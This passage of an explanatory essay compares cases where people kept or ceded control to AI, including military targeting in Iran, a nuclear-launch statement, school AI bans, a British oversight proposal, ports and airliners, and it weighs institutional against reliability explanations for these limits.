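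The public knows little about how much people decided in the Minab strike. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that a human makes the final decision, but also that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His statement about human decisions describes how the system is meant to work and is weak evidence of what happened that day.

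A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to check each target depends on how many officers share the work. With twenty officers on duty at all times, each would have nearly half an hour per target; with five, each would have about seven minutes. Planners may also have approved many of the targets weeks earlier. Outsiders cannot tell whether people kept control without knowing how long each approver had and how often anyone refused a strike.

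A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons. It did not specify what level was appropriate, and a system that recommends targets for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon. Human approval can therefore become a formality without anyone breaking the rule.

Rivalry may not have forced the pace of the strikes either. Iran was much weaker, so American commanders could probably have struck fewer targets a day without risking defeat. They may still have had military reasons to hurry, such as destroying missiles before Iran could launch them. Or they may have wanted practice for a war against a stronger enemy, which would make this a case of vicarious selection.

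### Who may launch nuclear weapons

The United States and China are much more dangerous rivals to each other than Iran is to either. Yet in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Politicians in Washington were already calling the two countries' contest over AI a race at the time.

Both sides gave up little by making this promise. Each has submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither gains much by letting a machine launch missiles a few minutes sooner, and a false alarm could destroy both countries. The promise fits the condition that rivalry forces delegation only when delegation gives a large advantage in the contest itself.

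Nobody has publicly reported a breach, but an outsider could hardly detect one, and the statement provided for no inspections. An AI system could also sort the satellite data, estimate whether an attack was under way and recommend a response without breaching the statement, because the president would still control the decision in the sense the two leaders meant. Yet a president with ten minutes to decide might have no way to question the system's advice.

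### School districts and a British proposal

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Competition hardly affects such decisions, because a school district does not go bankrupt if students elsewhere use AI for schoolwork, and most families will not move to another district over it.

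It is too early to say whether these limits will hold, and students can still use AI at home. The evidence behind the limits is also thin. A Stanford review, which Education Week covered in November, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. These findings bear on how schools should use AI, but they don't support a complete ban.

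Governments have found it harder to agree on limits that bind one another. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

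This proposal has not yet limited anything. The United States belongs to the G20, and eleven days earlier President Trump had told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Waiting for other countries makes sense for rules on building the most powerful systems, since developers could move abroad, but much less sense for rules on AI in British hospitals and benefit offices.

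### The decisions compared

| Case | Rivalry | Who decided | What people handed over | Limit | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Strong in the industry | An executive | Most code writing and much of the review | None from outside | Human review fell from 89% to 68% of changes |
| East and Gulf Coast ports | Weak with foreign ports, stronger at home | Union and employers | Some crane movements | No full automation before October 2030 | So far, with a dispute over partial automation |
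| European airliners | Strong | Regulator | Nothing new | Two pilots | Yes |
| Targeting in Iran | War against a weaker enemy | US military | Help in choosing targets | A human makes the final decision | Unknown |
| Nuclear launch | Very strong | Two presidents | Nothing that is known | Joint statement | No known breach, but nobody can check |
| School districts | Weak | Local officials | Nothing in the classes covered | Ban or moratorium | Too early to say |

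The strength of competition does not reliably predict how much control people handed over. Airlines compete at least as hard as software companies do, but a regulator kept both pilots in the cockpit, while no outside body protected the role of human code reviewers. Who had the authority to refuse seems to have mattered more. Six cases cannot prove this, especially since the gains from delegation also differed. A mistake in a program usually does less harm than a mistake in an aircraft, and the software company might have kept its reviewers if one bad change could kill 300 people.

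### Institutions or unreliable machines?

Several of these limits fit the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They contrast this with technological determinism, by which they mean the belief that superintelligence will overcome every such obstacle. They find that belief among heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, among some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI down because they too expect it to overwhelm everything else.

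When someone predicts that AI will cure most diseases, a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the trials but should also ask how to make them faster. If institutions set the pace, the people who run them can also speed it up, and a regulator under pressure might approve AI unwisely.

Two of the three had made an earlier version of the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that adoption lags far behind invention wherever mistakes are dangerous. With self-driving cars, for example, competition has rewarded caution. Uber sold its self-driving business after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis after a serious accident and the loss of a permit, while the more careful Waymo expanded. Waymo did hand control to its cars,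 which drive with nobody at the wheel, but only after years of testing.

One reply is that people keep control today because AI systems still make mistakes, and will give it up when the systems improve. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will learn to do everything a person can do, including managing other AI systems. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing any job and train the next model on the recordings. On this view, companies will accept the delay of human review only until an AI system can review better.

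Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the remaining gap will close so easily. They think AI is advancing quickly on tasks whose answers a computer can check and much more slowly on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. But the test used systems available in 2026, and newer systems have made many such findings outdated within a year or two.

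Both sides expect people to keep control of unreliable machines, so such cases, including EASA's decision, cannot settle the dispute. Those who think institutions decide can point to the regulator, while those who think reliability decides can point to its reason, which was that current cockpits had not proved safe enough. A better test would come if a new cockpit could monitor a pilot's health and alertness and performed well for years with two pilots aboard. EASA has said that such evidence might open the way to new kinds of operation. If it then allowed one pilot, the reliability explanation would look stronger, and if it still refused, the cause would have to be politics, the pilots' unions or public fear.

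The ports are a more useful example because automated equipment already works elsewhere. American dockworkers won their limit on automation by stopping trade along a whole coast, not by showing that robot vehicles crash. This supports Kapoor and colleagues, though the limit may have been easy to accept because automation promised only a modest gain. Self-driving cars offer a similar test. Kapoor and colleagues say that the cars are already safer than human drivers and still meet resistance, so reliability alone has not been enough to remove the limits on them.

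Iran and the software company also count against the reply, but they are the opposite kind of case, since people gave AI a larger role before anyone had established how reliable it was. At the software company, AI reviews overtook human ones soon after the order of June 2025. The share of code written by AI rose fastest only after a much better model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, came out that November. Better models may well explain why AI wrote so much of the code, but the shift in reviewing began earlier and coincided with a management decision.

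Schools are an unusual case because better AI may strengthen the argument for limiting its use. If an AI system can write a perfect essay, a child has even less reason to learn to write one. Similarly, greater accuracy would not weaken the case for the nuclear statement if its purpose is to keep a person answerable for the decision, because a more accurate system would not do that.

The reply is strongest where a limit depends on the power to strike, as at Lynn and on the docks, because better machines could let employers manage without the strikers. The ban on full automation therefore protects the dockworkers' power as well as their jobs. The contract expires on 30 September 2030, and by then the machines will almost certainly be better and cheaper. Employers will have a stronger reason to refuse another ban, but they will still need the union's members to move containers when the talks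 begin.
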